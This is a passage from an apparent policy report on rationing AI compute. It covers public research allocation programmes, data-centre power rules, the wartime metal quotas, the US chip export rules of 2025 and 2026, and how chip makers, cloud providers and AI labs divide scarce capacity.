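A committee with a representative from every provider then matches the chosen projects to machines, and may change the machine or the amount. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the companies. The decision takes up to three months, and access takes another one to three weeks.

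Reviewers pay close attention to how applicants calculate the computing time they request. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) gives an example of a weak request for 18,000 hours on machines with four GPUs each, or 72,000 GPU-hours. The applicants cited experiments that had taken about 1,000 and 2,000 GPU-hours but did not show how they got from those figures to the total. A better request started from an earlier training run of 500 GPU-hours and listed how many runs each task would need.

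Projects have up to twelve months to use their computing time. Researchers who need to test their software first can apply for a smaller award lasting up to three months, and they get a decision within two weeks. Projects must submit progress reports and make their results public, and they can apply for more time. Michael and Middelkoop list no procedure for carrying unused hours past the twelve months.

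The programme is small by industry standards. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the pilot's first machines had about as much computing power as 5,000 H100s. Nearly 88% of that was in a single supercomputer due to shut down in October 2024. The list Dahan and colleagues presented in January 2026 included 1,360 chips of the H100 generation, along with older chips and capacity from companies. OpenAI was using more than a thousand times as many H100-equivalents.

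### Requests against supply

NAIRR's approval rate is known only roughly. In *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (2025), Antypas, the office's director, reported more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects. That is about 58%, but some requests may still have been under review. The figure also doesn't account for successful applicants who received less than they asked for.

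The Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which runs the national research computers, holds a yearly competition for large allocations. In 2025 it received 702 applications. More than 100 academics scored the projects, while technical staff checked whether each request was reasonable. The Alliance then set GPU amounts using the score, the technical case, past use, the research area and the size of the group.

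It measures GPU time in RGU-years, a unit that gives faster chips more weight.

| Canadian GPU time, RGU-years | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 6,164 | 19,475 |
| Requested | 23,990 | 43,862 |
| Granted | 5,022 | 13,673 |
| Share of request granted | 21% | 31% |

Capacity more than tripled in a year, but the share granted rose by only ten percentage points because requests nearly doubled. Some researchers had probably not applied earlier because their chances were poor. The Alliance also granted only 70% of its GPU capacity through the competition in 2025. Researchers without an award can use free chips at lower priority, including during time that winners leave unused.

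The 31% figure probably overstates the shortage. The Alliance complains that most applicants request more GPU time than they need and then fail to use it all. It attributes this to the difficulty of estimating, but applicants who expect cuts also have a reason to inflate their requests. If every group needed 100 units and expected to get 31% of its request, each would ask for 323 units and receive what it needed, but the official figures would still show that the programme met less than a third of demand. The staff checks and the records of past use should prevent inflation on that scale.

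The UK's start-up programme received even larger requests compared with the capacity available. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours in three months. If Isambard-AI never stood idle, it would supply

5,448 chips × 8,760 hours = 47.7 million GPU-hours a year.

The start-ups had therefore asked for about 1.4 years of the whole machine's time, though they would have had to share the machine with every university researcher in the country. In response, the government doubled the programme's supply. Sovereign AI did not give the new total or the number of successful applicants, so the approval rate is unknown.

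The open access call for larger projects had a budget of 8 million GPU-hours, enough for 160 projects of the smallest permitted size or five of the largest.

China relies more on payment. In *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (2025), Nagar and Eaves describe a national effort to make computing power available like a utility, with researchers paying for what they use. The effort connects computing centres across the country, and Chinese cities have launched more than 30 centres of their own. India also has a public marketplace for AI computing, which Nagar and Eaves considered to be at an early stage in 2025. They don't give figures showing how much demand goes unmet in either country.

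### Who benefits from merit review

People who run and support shared computers disagree about which allocation is fair. *FAIR-Compute* (2026) surveyed ten of them, mostly people who represent users, and they variously favoured scientific merit, equal access, national priorities, and shares in proportion to research funding. The sample is too small to represent the field, but public programmes differ in much the same way.

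Merit review may favour researchers who already have good access. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that the most research-intensive American universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on shared national resources between 2014 and 2023. Those universities have many of the researchers who need large machines, so the figure doesn't prove bias. But NAIRR reviewers consider a team's experience, and the UK's open access call scored applicants on their previous use of GPUs. Someone who has never had a large grant will find both criteria harder to meet. The Gateway route partly offsets this disadvantage by favouring newcomers and letting them build a record.

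A team's experience helps predict whether it will waste its computing time, but it is less useful for judging harm, because a team capable of training a dangerous model would probably also score well on experience.

### What the criteria say about harm

The published criteria for these programmes don't require anyone to assess what the resulting AI system could do. Some of what the programmes do check can sound like a safety review.

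| Programme | Scientific merit or feasibility | Research security | Ethics | What the AI system could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Gateway | Scored | Principles on partners and collaboration | Not scored | No assessment required |
| UK AI open access call | Scored | Questions on the form, not scored | Scored | No assessment required |
| US NAIRR | Scored | Users must work in the US, and some machines require citizenship | Not scored | No assessment required |
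| Canada, 2025 competition | Scored | Not among the criteria | Not scored | No assessment required |

Scientific reviewers judge whether a project is worthwhile and likely to succeed, so a model that designs toxic molecules very well might get high marks for feasibility. Research security reviews cover who takes part and who might obtain sensitive work. They could stop a hostile government's agent from joining a project, but they would not prevent a trustworthy team from building something dangerous by accident.

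For ethics review, UKRI asked open access applicants to identify "ethical or responsible research and innovation considerations" and explain how they would manage them. Applicants could discuss misuse here, and reviewers could mark down a proposal that ignored it. But UKRI gives reviewers no list of dangerous abilities and requires no test of the finished model. Reviewers give each proposal one overall star rating, and a proposal can earn three stars by meeting most of the criteria, so a reviewer could rate a project "good" even if its answer on ethics was poor.

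NAIRR also funds research on AI safety. In the programme's first call, in early 2024, NSF gave priority to projects on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", and security and trust are still among its research priorities. This supports the study of dangerous systems, but reviewers don't have to check whether other projects are dangerous.

University ethics boards, export laws and the terms of use for individual machines may catch some dangerous projects, but an awarding agency that relies on them cannot be sure that anyone will check for the relevant risks.

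The best defence of the present rules is that public grants are small. Even the largest UK award, 1.4 million GPU-hours, is about a fifth of what a training run at the European threshold needs. A Gateway project would need 700 times its award to reach that threshold. If the main danger comes from the most powerful general-purpose models, public programmes are a minor concern compared with the large AI companies, and a long safety questionnaire would mostly delay harmless research.

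That defence doesn't cover specialised models. Training the protein model AlphaFold 2, for example, would take less than about 70,000 GPU-hours on chips like Isambard-AI's, which fits within a medium-sized UK award. Engineering biology was one of the open access call's priority areas, and the start-up programme has attracted companies building cybersecurity tools. Most of this work is presumably beneficial, but researchers in both fields could build dangerous systems without the computing power of a leading AI company.

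Researchers can also adapt a model that someone else has trained, which may take very little computing time. AISI expects that a downloadable model may match the hacking ability of GPT-6.2 Astra in 2027. If one does, a single Gateway award could probably provide enough computing time for more than a hundred attempts like those in AISI's December test.

NAIRR requires projects to share their results openly, which makes it harder to correct the mistake of giving computing time to a project that produces a dangerous model. The rule is reasonable because the public pays for much of the work and other researchers can check and build on it. But an agency would have to notice a dangerous model before the project published its weights, and so far NAIRR requires only progress reports and a final report.

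Governments could modestly improve the process by asking applicants whether they will train or adapt a model for biological design or cyberattacks, and sending a specialist only the applications from those who say yes. Most applicants would answer no, which would take perhaps a minute. The question would miss people who lie and dangers nobody has thought of, but it would at least bring the known dangers to someone qualified to judge them.

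### Singapore's pause on data centres

Singapore rationed private data centres because of their electricity use. The city-state has little land and few sources of renewable energy, and by 2020 data centres used about 7% of its electricity. The government stopped approving new ones in 2019. In January 2022 it announced that it would allow some again, and in July it invited companies to compete for 60 megawatts of new capacity.

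The main technical criterion was power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total electricity use divided by the amount its computers use. Applicants needed a PUE of 1.3 or lower, which meant that cooling and other overheads could add at most 30% to the electricity the computers used. They also had to meet a high standard for green buildings, and officials considered what each project would do for Singapore's economy and international connections.

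In July 2023 the government chose Microsoft, Equinix, the Chinese data-centre company GDS, and a partnership between AirTrunk and TikTok's owner ByteDance. Together they received about 80 megawatts, a third more than the government had advertised. By the same rough figures used for the Maine bill, that would power about 63,000 H100s. If linked together, those chips could reach the European training threshold in under five days.

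In 2024 the government announced plans for at least 300 megawatts more. A second competition, opened in December 2025, offered at least 200 megawatts and required a PUE of 1.25 or better and at least half of the power from green sources. None of these criteria concerns the AI systems that companies might train in the buildings. A stricter PUE limit allows more computing for the same electricity. With a 100-megawatt supply, the computers get about 77 megawatts at a PUE of 1.3 and 80 at 1.25.

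The pause also encouraged developers to build in the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor. That relieved Singapore's grid, as the government intended, but as with the Maine bill, local companies could still rent machines across the border.

### Connecting to the grid in Texas

Under Texas's Senate Bill 6, which the governor signed in June 2025, any customer that wants a new grid connection of 75 megawatts or more must meet special conditions. A developer that meets them does not have to beat rival projects on merit, whereas Singapore compares proposals and picks the best.

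Several of the conditions deal with exaggerated demand, which is also a problem in Canada's computing competition. Developers often request power at several sites when they intend to build at only one, so grid planners cannot tell how much power will be needed. The Texas law now requires applicants to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control the site and provide financial security. Applicants for public computing time, by contrast, risk little by asking for too much.

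The law also requires large customers connected after 2025 to be able to cut their power use when the grid operator has to impose blackouts, and it lets the operator order some sites to switch to their own backup generators. The state can therefore reduce a data centre's power when its demand threatens other users, without ending its long-term connection.

Regulators can write rules that cut data centres' electricity use during a shortage because they understand the harm. Engineers can measure how much electricity a site draws, forecast when the grid will run short and calculate how much demand to remove, and they know that removing it will help immediately. Nobody can yet assess the risk from a dangerous AI system in the same way.

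## Quotas and priority orders set by governments

Governments also intervene in sales between private companies. They can set a quota, which limits how much a buyer may receive, or issue a priority order, which makes a supplier serve certain buyers first. During the Second World War, the United States tried priorities for scarce metals, then switched to quotas when the priorities stopped working. Its recent export rules for AI chips also rely mostly on quotas.

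### Priority ratings for wartime metals

In 1941, American factories could not get enough steel, copper and aluminium to make both weapons and civilian goods. Several agencies, including the Army-Navy Munitions Board, rated contracts by their importance to the war, and manufacturers had to fill the higher-rated orders first. The ratings used the letters A, B and C, each with ten numbered grades, and A-1 was the highest.

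*The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes how priority ratings lost their meaning. Officials gave up nothing by issuing an A-1 rating, and it protected them from blame if the contract ran late. The main contractors could also rate their orders to subcontractors, and they tended to choose A-1 too.

A mill with 100 tons of steel, A-1 orders for 60 tons and lower-rated orders for 90 can fill the A-1 orders and divide the other 40 tons among the rest. If officials then raise every order to A-1, the mill has top-rated orders for 150 tons and cannot tell from the ratings which 50 tons to refuse. By November 1941, an A-1 rating had become a "hunting license" that let its holder look for materials but did not guarantee them. That month officials split A-1 into ten new grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and they later added ratings above those, up to AAA. Orders soon crowded into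 each new top grade as well.

The War Production Board, created in January 1942 to run the war economy, first tried to allocate scarce materials by collecting reports on every manufacturer's contracts and stocks and deciding how much each could buy. This Production Requirements Plan covered a long list of materials, and the Board had too few people to run it. Time magazine wrote that red tape had "strangled" it.

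### The Controlled Materials Plan

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker, joined the Board in the autumn of 1942 and produced a replacement within six weeks. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) covered only carbon steel, alloy steel, copper and aluminium, and only in listed shapes. It worked as follows:

1. Each "claimant agency", such as the Navy or the Office of Civilian Supply, estimated how much of each metal its programmes needed.
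2. The Board compared these requests with the expected supply.
3. A committee of the Board gave each agency a fixed quantity.
4. The agency cut its programmes to fit, then divided its quantity among its main contractors. Each share came with a number that served as a ration ticket.
5. Contractors passed the numbers to their subcontractors along with their orders, until they reached the mills that supplied the metal.
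6. The mills reported their shipments to the Board. Anyone who cheated faced up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

Makers of standard parts, who sold to many different firms, got their metal allotments directly from the Board.

An agency could rate any number of contracts A-1, but it could not hand out 150 tons of steel if it had been given 100, so it had to decide which of its own projects mattered least. Under the plan, the Board controlled only the totals and left detailed choices to people who knew the projects. Landon-Lane and Rockoff therefore see the plan as a retreat from detailed central planning, although historians usually describe it as a move toward it.

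The plan started with seven claimant agencies. There were fourteen by August 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated Methods Distribution Materials and Fabricated Parts* (1943). The table shows the fourth quarter of 1943, with the expected supply of each metal set at 100. It is calculated from the Board's figures, as Landon-Lane and Rockoff report them.

| Metal | Agencies requested | Board allotted | Agencies passed on to contractors |
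|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel | 127 | 109 | 103 |
| Alloy steel | 122 | 108 | 100 |
| Copper | 131 | 105 | 96 |
| Copper alloys | 120 | 104 | 100 |
| Aluminium | 103 | 93 | 88 |

Agencies asked for more than they needed because they expected cuts, as applicants for Canadian computing time seem to do. The Board gave out more carbon steel than it expected the mills to make, perhaps to keep pressure on them to produce. But the agencies did not use everything they received. Landon-Lane and Rockoff conclude that the ration tickets were worth little by then, because the shortage had nearly ended. American copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminium production in October, as orders fell.

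Some officials also got around the quotas. The office that distributed aluminium to aircraft makers overstated its needs and, for about two quarters, didn't cut its production plans to match what it had received.

### Whether the plan raised production

Many historians credited the plan with a large rise in arms production. Eliot Janeway wrote in 1951 that it "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower", and noted that munitions output rose from about $30 billion in 1942 to nearly $60 billion in 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff checked this against monthly figures and found that munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak by July 1943, when the plan became compulsory. Growth in most categories sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944. After allowing for the fall in unemployment, they found no statistically significant effect of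 the plan on any type of munitions.

They credit profit instead. The government paid well for weapons and financed new factories, so companies and workers rushed in, much as prospectors rushed to California in 1849. New plants then took time to build and to become efficient.

The monthly figures are strong evidence against Janeway's claim, but they are weaker evidence about whether the metal went to the right factories, because a total counts surplus guns as well as urgently needed ships. Landon-Lane and Rockoff looked for more efficient use of metal and found only a small, doubtful improvement in munitions output per ton of steel. The plan solved the problem of meaningless ratings, but perhaps only after the worst of the shortage had passed.

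Eight months passed between the announcement in November 1942 and the compulsory start, apparently because the Board struggled to find experienced staff. At the recent pace, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter would nearly double in that time.

### The AI diffusion rule of January 2025

In its last days in office, the Biden administration published a quota system for AI chips that covered the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, came from the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. It divided the world into three groups:

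- The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy chips for use within the group without a licence, if they certified that they would follow certain rules.
- Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, plus Macau. Officials would presume that they should refuse a licence.
- Everyone else, from India to Switzerland. These countries got quotas.

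By default, officials would approve licences for a country in the last group until its chips reached a cap of 790 million TPP, the export rules' measure of chip speed, and then refuse further ones. The bureau could double the cap for a government that promised to protect the chips. If its government had an agreement with Washington, a data-centre company that met strict security standards could apply for a separate allowance in each country, and this allowance grew over time. Any buyer outside the embargoed group could also receive a small quantity each year without a licence.

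An H100 has a TPP of 15,832. Dividing the limits by that figure gives the following numbers of chips:

| Limit | Total TPP | H100s, to the nearest hundred |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Country cap if doubled | 1,580 million | 99,800 |
| Approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
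| Same company, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| Same company, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 million | 269,900 |
| Same company, 2027 | 5,064 million | 319,900 |

All the company allowances are exact multiples of 15,825, which suggests that officials chose round numbers of H100s, such as 40,000 and 320,000, and then converted them into TPP. The allowances are running totals, so a company with 40,000 H100s in early 2025 could add only 60,000 by the end of that year.

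The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that approved companies' allowances did not count towards the country cap. Several approved companies could operate in the same country, each with its own allowance. By 2027, a single approved company could have had more than six times as many chips as all the unapproved buyers in that country combined, apart from small orders. The country cap therefore served mainly to push buyers towards the approved route, where officials could inspect security and demand regular reports.

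Approved companies based in the United States or a partner country had limits set as percentages instead of fixed numbers. They could place at most 25% of their computing power in other countries, and at most 7% in any one of them. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American company with a million H100s could thus have put up to 500,000 abroad, including up to 250,000 outside the partner countries. It would have needed at least four countries to place the full 250,000, because it could put no more than 70,000 in each.

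The rule is unclear about whether the country cap covers one year or three. One passage describes 790 million TPP as the total for 2025 to 2027. Under another, officials count the chips licensed "in a given calendar year". If the count had restarted each January, a country could have received nearly 150,000 H100s over the three years instead of 49,900. The three-year reading fits the rest of the rule better.

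Officials also tried to prevent hoarding by requiring applicants to show a purchase order and normally limiting licences to one year. This should have discouraged companies from reserving part of their country's cap for chips they might never buy. But licences counted against the cap as they were granted, so the first large buyer could still have used up most of it.

The bureau set no allocations for the years after 2027. It cited changes in national security needs, world politics and the AI industry, and promised to review the figures each year with three other departments. This was sensible, given how badly even specialists have predicted AI progress, but it made planning harder for buyers. A data centre that opened in 2027 would still need new chips in the early 2030s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the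 Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

### The January 2026 rule on chips for China

A year later the bureau set a different kind of quota. Officials had until then refused licences for advanced chips to China by default. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) told them to judge applications case by case for chips roughly at or below the level of Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. An exporter that meets the conditions gets a review but is not guaranteed a licence.

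The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The second limit matters because memory bandwidth often determines how fast a chip can run a large model. Both limits seem to be based on existing products, since the bureau names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples that qualify. The bureau gives no evidence that a chip with a TPP of 20,000 is safe and one with 22,000 is not.

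The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order for advanced chips beyond normal waiting times. The sale must not divert factory capacity from chips of similar or better quality for American users. TSMC's most advanced factories are full in 2026, so almost any large new production run could displace something else, and a strict reading of these conditions would block most sales of newly made chips. A looser reading would allow many, because nobody can observe what a factory would have made instead.

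For each product, exports to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of shipments to customers in the United States for use there. The preamble describes this in terms of product shipped, while the regulation itself uses total TPP, counted from the product's American launch to the date of the application. For a single chip model the two measures give the same answer:

maximum exports = 0.5 × US shipments to date.

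Suppose Nvidia has shipped 600,000 H200s to American customers. It could send up to 300,000 to China. At 15,832 TPP each, those chips would total about 4.75 billion TPP, or six times the country cap in the diffusion rule. If Nvidia had already exported 250,000 to China, a new application could cover another 50,000. At the limit, China would receive a third of the 900,000 chips shipped to the two countries. If American shipments later reached 800,000, the limit would rise to 400,000.

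Because the export limit is a ratio, it grows with the market, and officials do not have to forecast how many chips anyone will need. But the ratio sets no maximum number of exports. The more of a product American customers buy, the more of it can be exported, regardless of how the chips are used. The limit stops rising when American customers move on to a newer model.

Before chips are exported, a laboratory based in the United States must test a sample from each shipment to confirm the chips' performance. The laboratory chooses the sample and must have no financial interest in the sale. Because the testing must take place in the United States and the new policy covers only exports from there, chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States on their way to China. Testing lets officials intercept chips that are faster than declared, but it doesn't show how the chips will be used.

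The exporter has to rely on its customer for this. It must describe how the Chinese buyer will check its users and keep out military ones. It must also list any intended remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran, and verify that cloud customers will not pass on trained models to undisclosed parties. American officials may find these promises very hard to check inside a Chinese data centre.

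### Serving American buyers first

The GAIN AI Act, a bill that Senator Jim Banks sponsored in 2025, would have written a similar preference for American buyers into law. Companies that wanted to sell advanced chips to China and other countries under an arms embargo would have had to offer them to American customers first and certify that the sale would not cause a backlog of American orders. The Senate included the proposal in its version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final law that December.

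How much such a rule restricts exports depends on how many chips American customers order. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips to sell and American customers want 80,000. It can export 20,000. If those customers fear a shortage and order 120,000, it can export none, even if they later cancel half. In a year like 2026, the bill could have worked much like an export ban, and hoarding would have made it stricter.

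The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 at the start of the Korean War, already lets the US president make companies accept contracts needed for national defence and fill them before others. The Commerce Department runs the system for most industrial goods and uses two ratings. DX orders come before DO orders, and both come before ordinary ones.

If a company ships 10,000 chips a week and receives a rated order for 25,000 to be delivered as soon as possible, its other customers may wait an extra two and a half weeks. The government still has to pay for the chips. It could use such an order to equip a laboratory that tests dangerous models, if the work qualified as national defence. But an order to Nvidia does not bind TSMC in Taiwan or the memory makers in South Korea, so the government gets its chips sooner without adding much to supply.

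The Act also requires the president to make certain findings before officials can control how a material is distributed across the civilian market. The material must be scarce, critical and essential to defence, and the government must be unable to meet its needs otherwise without serious disruption. The Act is therefore a possible legal basis for a version of the Controlled Materials Plan for compute in an emergency, but a weak one for everyday allocation.

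Priority orders caused problems again soon after the Act passed. The National Production Authority, which managed materials during the Korean War, replaced what Time called a "tangle of stopgap priorities" with a new Controlled Materials Plan for defence production. Priority orders work best when officials use few of them. If a government declared every AI project urgent, the label would soon no longer show which projects should come first, as happened with the A-1 rating.

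### What each quantity was meant to control

The wartime planners knew what they were trying to prevent. An arms factory would stop if it ran out of steel, and any steel given to one factory was unavailable to the others. Governments count chips just as carefully under the export rules, but the number of chips is a much less reliable guide to the harm those rules are meant to prevent.

| Quantity | Harm it was meant to limit | What it misses |
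|---|---|---|
| Tons of metal per agency, 1943 | Arms factories running short | Shortages of engines, valves and labour |
| TPP per country or company, 2025 | Training of the most advanced models where they might be stolen or misused | Harm from weaker models or through internet access |
| TPP and memory speed per chip, 2026 | China getting the best chips | Large clusters of permitted chips |
| Exports as a share of US shipments, 2026 | China catching up with US computing capacity | What either country uses its chips for |
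| American orders first | American buyers waiting | Dangerous projects by American buyers |

The diffusion rule comes closest to basing its limits on a danger. The bureau worried that advanced models could help people without expertise build weapons of mass destruction, and could support cyberattacks, military operations and mass surveillance. It therefore estimated the cluster size needed to train the most advanced models and set company allowances about 12 months behind that, so a company growing at the permitted rate would always be roughly one generation late.

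This approach assumes that the newest models are the most dangerous and that a year is long enough to learn what they can do. The bureau said one benefit of the rule was that it would allow "a fuller understanding of the risks" before the largest clusters spread. This is the option-value argument for waiting, which works only if someone tests the models during that year.

The bureau gave no comparable calculation for the country cap, which did not match the rule's own threshold for dangerous models very well. The rule required a licence to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, because officials expected these models to lower the barriers to serious harm. At the speed assumed earlier, the 49,900 H100s allowed under the country cap could complete such a training run in about 58 days, while the 1,700 chips of a small order would take more than four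 and a half years. The small-order limit kept a buyer well away from the threshold for at least a year or two, but the country cap would have allowed the training run if one buyer had linked all the chips.

The 2026 conditions had a different purpose, which was to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding American capabilities or supply. Limiting exports to half the American level serves that aim for any one product, although Chinese buyers can add chips from other sources. But it does not limit a danger that depends on the absolute amount of computing. If linked together, the 300,000 H200s in the example above could reach 10^26 operations in under ten days.

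### The case for quotas and the objections to them

The main advantage of a quota is that it limits the total computing capacity allocated, even when officials misjudge an applicant. Merit review sets no such limit, so nothing caps the harm if reviewers approve many dangerous projects. Chips are also easy to count, and companies can plan around a published limit. By Weitzman's reasoning, a quota may also suit large training runs better than a fee.

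Critics object that the limits are arbitrary. India and Luxembourg would have had the same country cap, even though India has about 2,000 times as many people. Some arbitrariness is unavoidable when nobody knows how much computing is dangerous, and a clear limit can be better than leaving each case to an official's judgement. Still, a uniform cap would have restricted many harmless uses in India while letting a buyer in a tiny country assemble one of the world's larger clusters.

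The chip industry objected on more commercial grounds. Its American trade association, SIA (2025), called the diffusion rule flawed and warned that the United States might lose markets to competing technologies. If foreign buyers turned to Chinese chips, a tight American cap would reduce American sales without reducing computing by the same amount, and Washington would no longer know who had the machines. The strength of this objection depends on how many good chips China can make for export. The threat is limited as long as Chinese manufacturers struggle to supply their own market, but a cap designed to last several years should allow for their progress.

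Evasion is a more immediate problem. The bureau cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. The lowest estimate of chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 290,000 H100-equivalents, almost six times the country cap. Buyers would also have had a reason to split orders, because the cap counted only licensed chips. Thirty companies in one country, each taking its full small-order amount, could have received about 51,000 H100s a year, slightly more than the whole cap. The bureau tried to prevent this by banning sales through distributors and requiring each buyer to certify its yearly total, but these checks would be less effective against a group of shell companies than against a careless buyer.

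Fixed caps also loosen as models become more efficient. If efficiency rises fivefold each year, as assumed earlier, then after two years the country cap would allow as much work as about 1.25 million H100s could have done at the start. A cap meant to keep a particular ability out of reach, such as help with a biological weapon, would have to shrink every year.

A cap meant to keep buyers behind the leading developers, by contrast, has to rise over time, because those developers keep building larger clusters and a fixed cap becomes stricter relative to them. By the end of 2025, the country cap of 49,900 chips equalled only about 3% of what OpenAI was using. The bureau raised the company allowances eightfold between early 2025 and 2027 for this reason. The increase kept pace with the leading developers but let approved companies pass any fixed level of danger sooner.

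## How chip makers, cloud providers and AI companies ration capacity

Export quotas and priority orders limit who may buy AI chips, but within those limits companies make most of the decisions about who gets them. TSMC decides whose designs to manufacture, and a designer such as Nvidia decides which orders to fill first. A cloud provider sets the terms for renting out its machines. An AI company divides its capacity among research teams and products, and limits how much customers can use each product. These companies rarely have to explain their choices to the people who lose out.

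### Factories and chip designers

TSMC mostly doesn't sell its factory time to the highest bidders. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company's chairman, C.C. Wei, told journalists in June that customers wanted more than it could make. Wei also said he would like to charge more but would avoid the abrupt increases that some memory makers had imposed, according to The Standard's *TSMC working hard to meet chip demand, would 'like' to hike prices*. If TSMC charges less than customers are willing to pay, more companies want factory time than it can serve, and it has to choose among them by something other than price.

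TSMC apparently favours large, long-standing customers. Maruccia, in *TSMC's 3nm capacity is now reserved for its biggest customers only*, cites a report by the trade newspaper DigiTimes that much of the capacity on one of TSMC's most advanced processes goes to Apple and Nvidia, while Intel and AMD get smaller amounts. Broadcom, which designs specialised AI chips, has reportedly had trouble increasing production. TSMC has not confirmed these shares.

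There is little public evidence on how Nvidia ranks its customers' orders. Large customers use several chip designers to make it harder for any one to shut them out. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said that OpenAI relies mainly on Nvidia but also uses chips from AMD and Cerebras and is developing its own. Anthropic uses Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's. Most of these designs still depend on TSMC's factories.

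### Cloud contracts

Cloud providers ration capacity largely by requiring financial commitments from customers. Besides multiyear contracts and deposits of up to 30%, some now require a start-up to find a guarantor who will pay if it can't, according to Hindustan Times.

These terms are especially hard on customers with short projects. In 2025 a start-up backed by the investment firm Y Combinator needed 120 GPUs for a two-month training run and could not find a suitable contract, according to an unnamed person familiar with the firm. At the April 2026 rate for Blackwell chips, two months on 120 GPUs would cost about $720,000. A three-year contract for the same chips would cost $12.9 million, and a 30% deposit would be $3.9 million, more than five times the cost of the two-month run. Even if the long contract halved the hourly rate, the deposit would still be well over double the cost of the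 run.

Y Combinator responded by opening a cluster for its own start-ups in July 2026. Other venture capital firms reserve chips and rent them to the companies they back, or guarantee those companies' contracts. One of them, Radical Ventures, tells cloud providers about start-ups before it has decided whether to invest, so that capacity will be available. Investors therefore also influence who gets chips, and they choose companies mainly for their expected profits.

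Long contracts also make customers bear the risk of a bad forecast. A start-up can go bankrupt if it rents too much capacity, and may have to turn users away if it rents too little. Even after signing, a customer may not get the capacity it was promised, as happened to Arcee, which develops open-source models, when its partner's data centre was delayed. Some start-ups have turned to providers with poor security, where their models are presumably easier to steal. And long contracts go against Collingridge's advice to keep decisions easy to correct.

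### A lease from one rival and a refusal from another

Anthropic's search for capacity in 2026 shows how much can depend on a few executives. In late March, according to unnamed people cited by Hindustan Times, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown visited Elon Musk, who runs the competitor xAI, to negotiate a lease. On May 6, Anthropic announced it would rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by Musk's company SpaceX. The site has more than 300 megawatts of power and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. If each GPU is counted as one H100, the lease would add nearly a fifth to the capacity Epoch AI estimated Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

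The lease was part of a deal worth up to $45 billion over several years. Musk had publicly criticised Anthropic, but he now wrote that its senior staff had impressed him and that "No one set off my evil detector." Any formal checks SpaceX made on its customer are not public.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also asked Meta's chief AI officer for computing capacity. Meta debated the request and decided against it for now. This account comes entirely from unnamed sources, and Meta's reasons are unknown, though it may simply have needed the chips itself.

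### Dividing capacity inside a company

Google once tried an internal market in which teams bid for computing resources. Its AI researchers now compete through a formal allocation process, but co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides it and moves capacity to projects he considers important. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, was frustrated by how little went to long-term research. Hindustan Times attributes both claims to unnamed people.

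Even a prominent researcher can lose computing capacity to another project. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, who had left to start his own company. Less than two years later he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's allocation in favour of another project, and soon afterwards he left for OpenAI.

At least in 2024, OpenAI managers reviewed each team's computing budget every quarter. Researchers who needed more between reviews could request extra "flex" compute, according to anonymous sources in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Brockman told Kim that the company's "most intense internal conversations" were about dividing up compute.

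AI companies' products compete for machines with research and with each other. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* describes a video in which OpenAI's Greg Brockman complained that demand for image generation and other products made it hard to invest in research. OpenAI shut down its video-generation app Sora partly to free capacity for coding and business products, according to Hindustan Times. Between October 2025 and late March 2026, customers' use of OpenAI's programming interface rose from six billion to 15 billion tokens a minute. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said publicly that the company was giving up some projects because it lacked compute.

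### Limits on users

When a company runs short of capacity, its customers face limits or outages. Anthropic's peak-hour limits applied from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. One customer, who had not reached the limit for weeks, complained of reaching it in about 45 minutes.

Over the 90 days to April 8, the service that lets other companies' software use Claude was available 98.95% of the time, so it was down for nearly 23 hours. Software companies typically promise 99.99%, which would have allowed about 13 minutes of downtime. Outages are a particularly poor way to ration capacity because they cut off urgent and trivial work alike. One business customer, Retool, moved its AI agent to an OpenAI model even though its chief executive preferred Claude.

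The SpaceX lease and other deals let Anthropic relax its limits. On May 6 it ended the peak-hour reduction for individual subscribers to its programming tool, Claude Code, and doubled the amount that paying customers could use in each five-hour period. The peak-hour limits had lasted about six weeks.

Usage limits cap how much people can use a model regardless of their purpose, so companies need separate safeguards against misuse.

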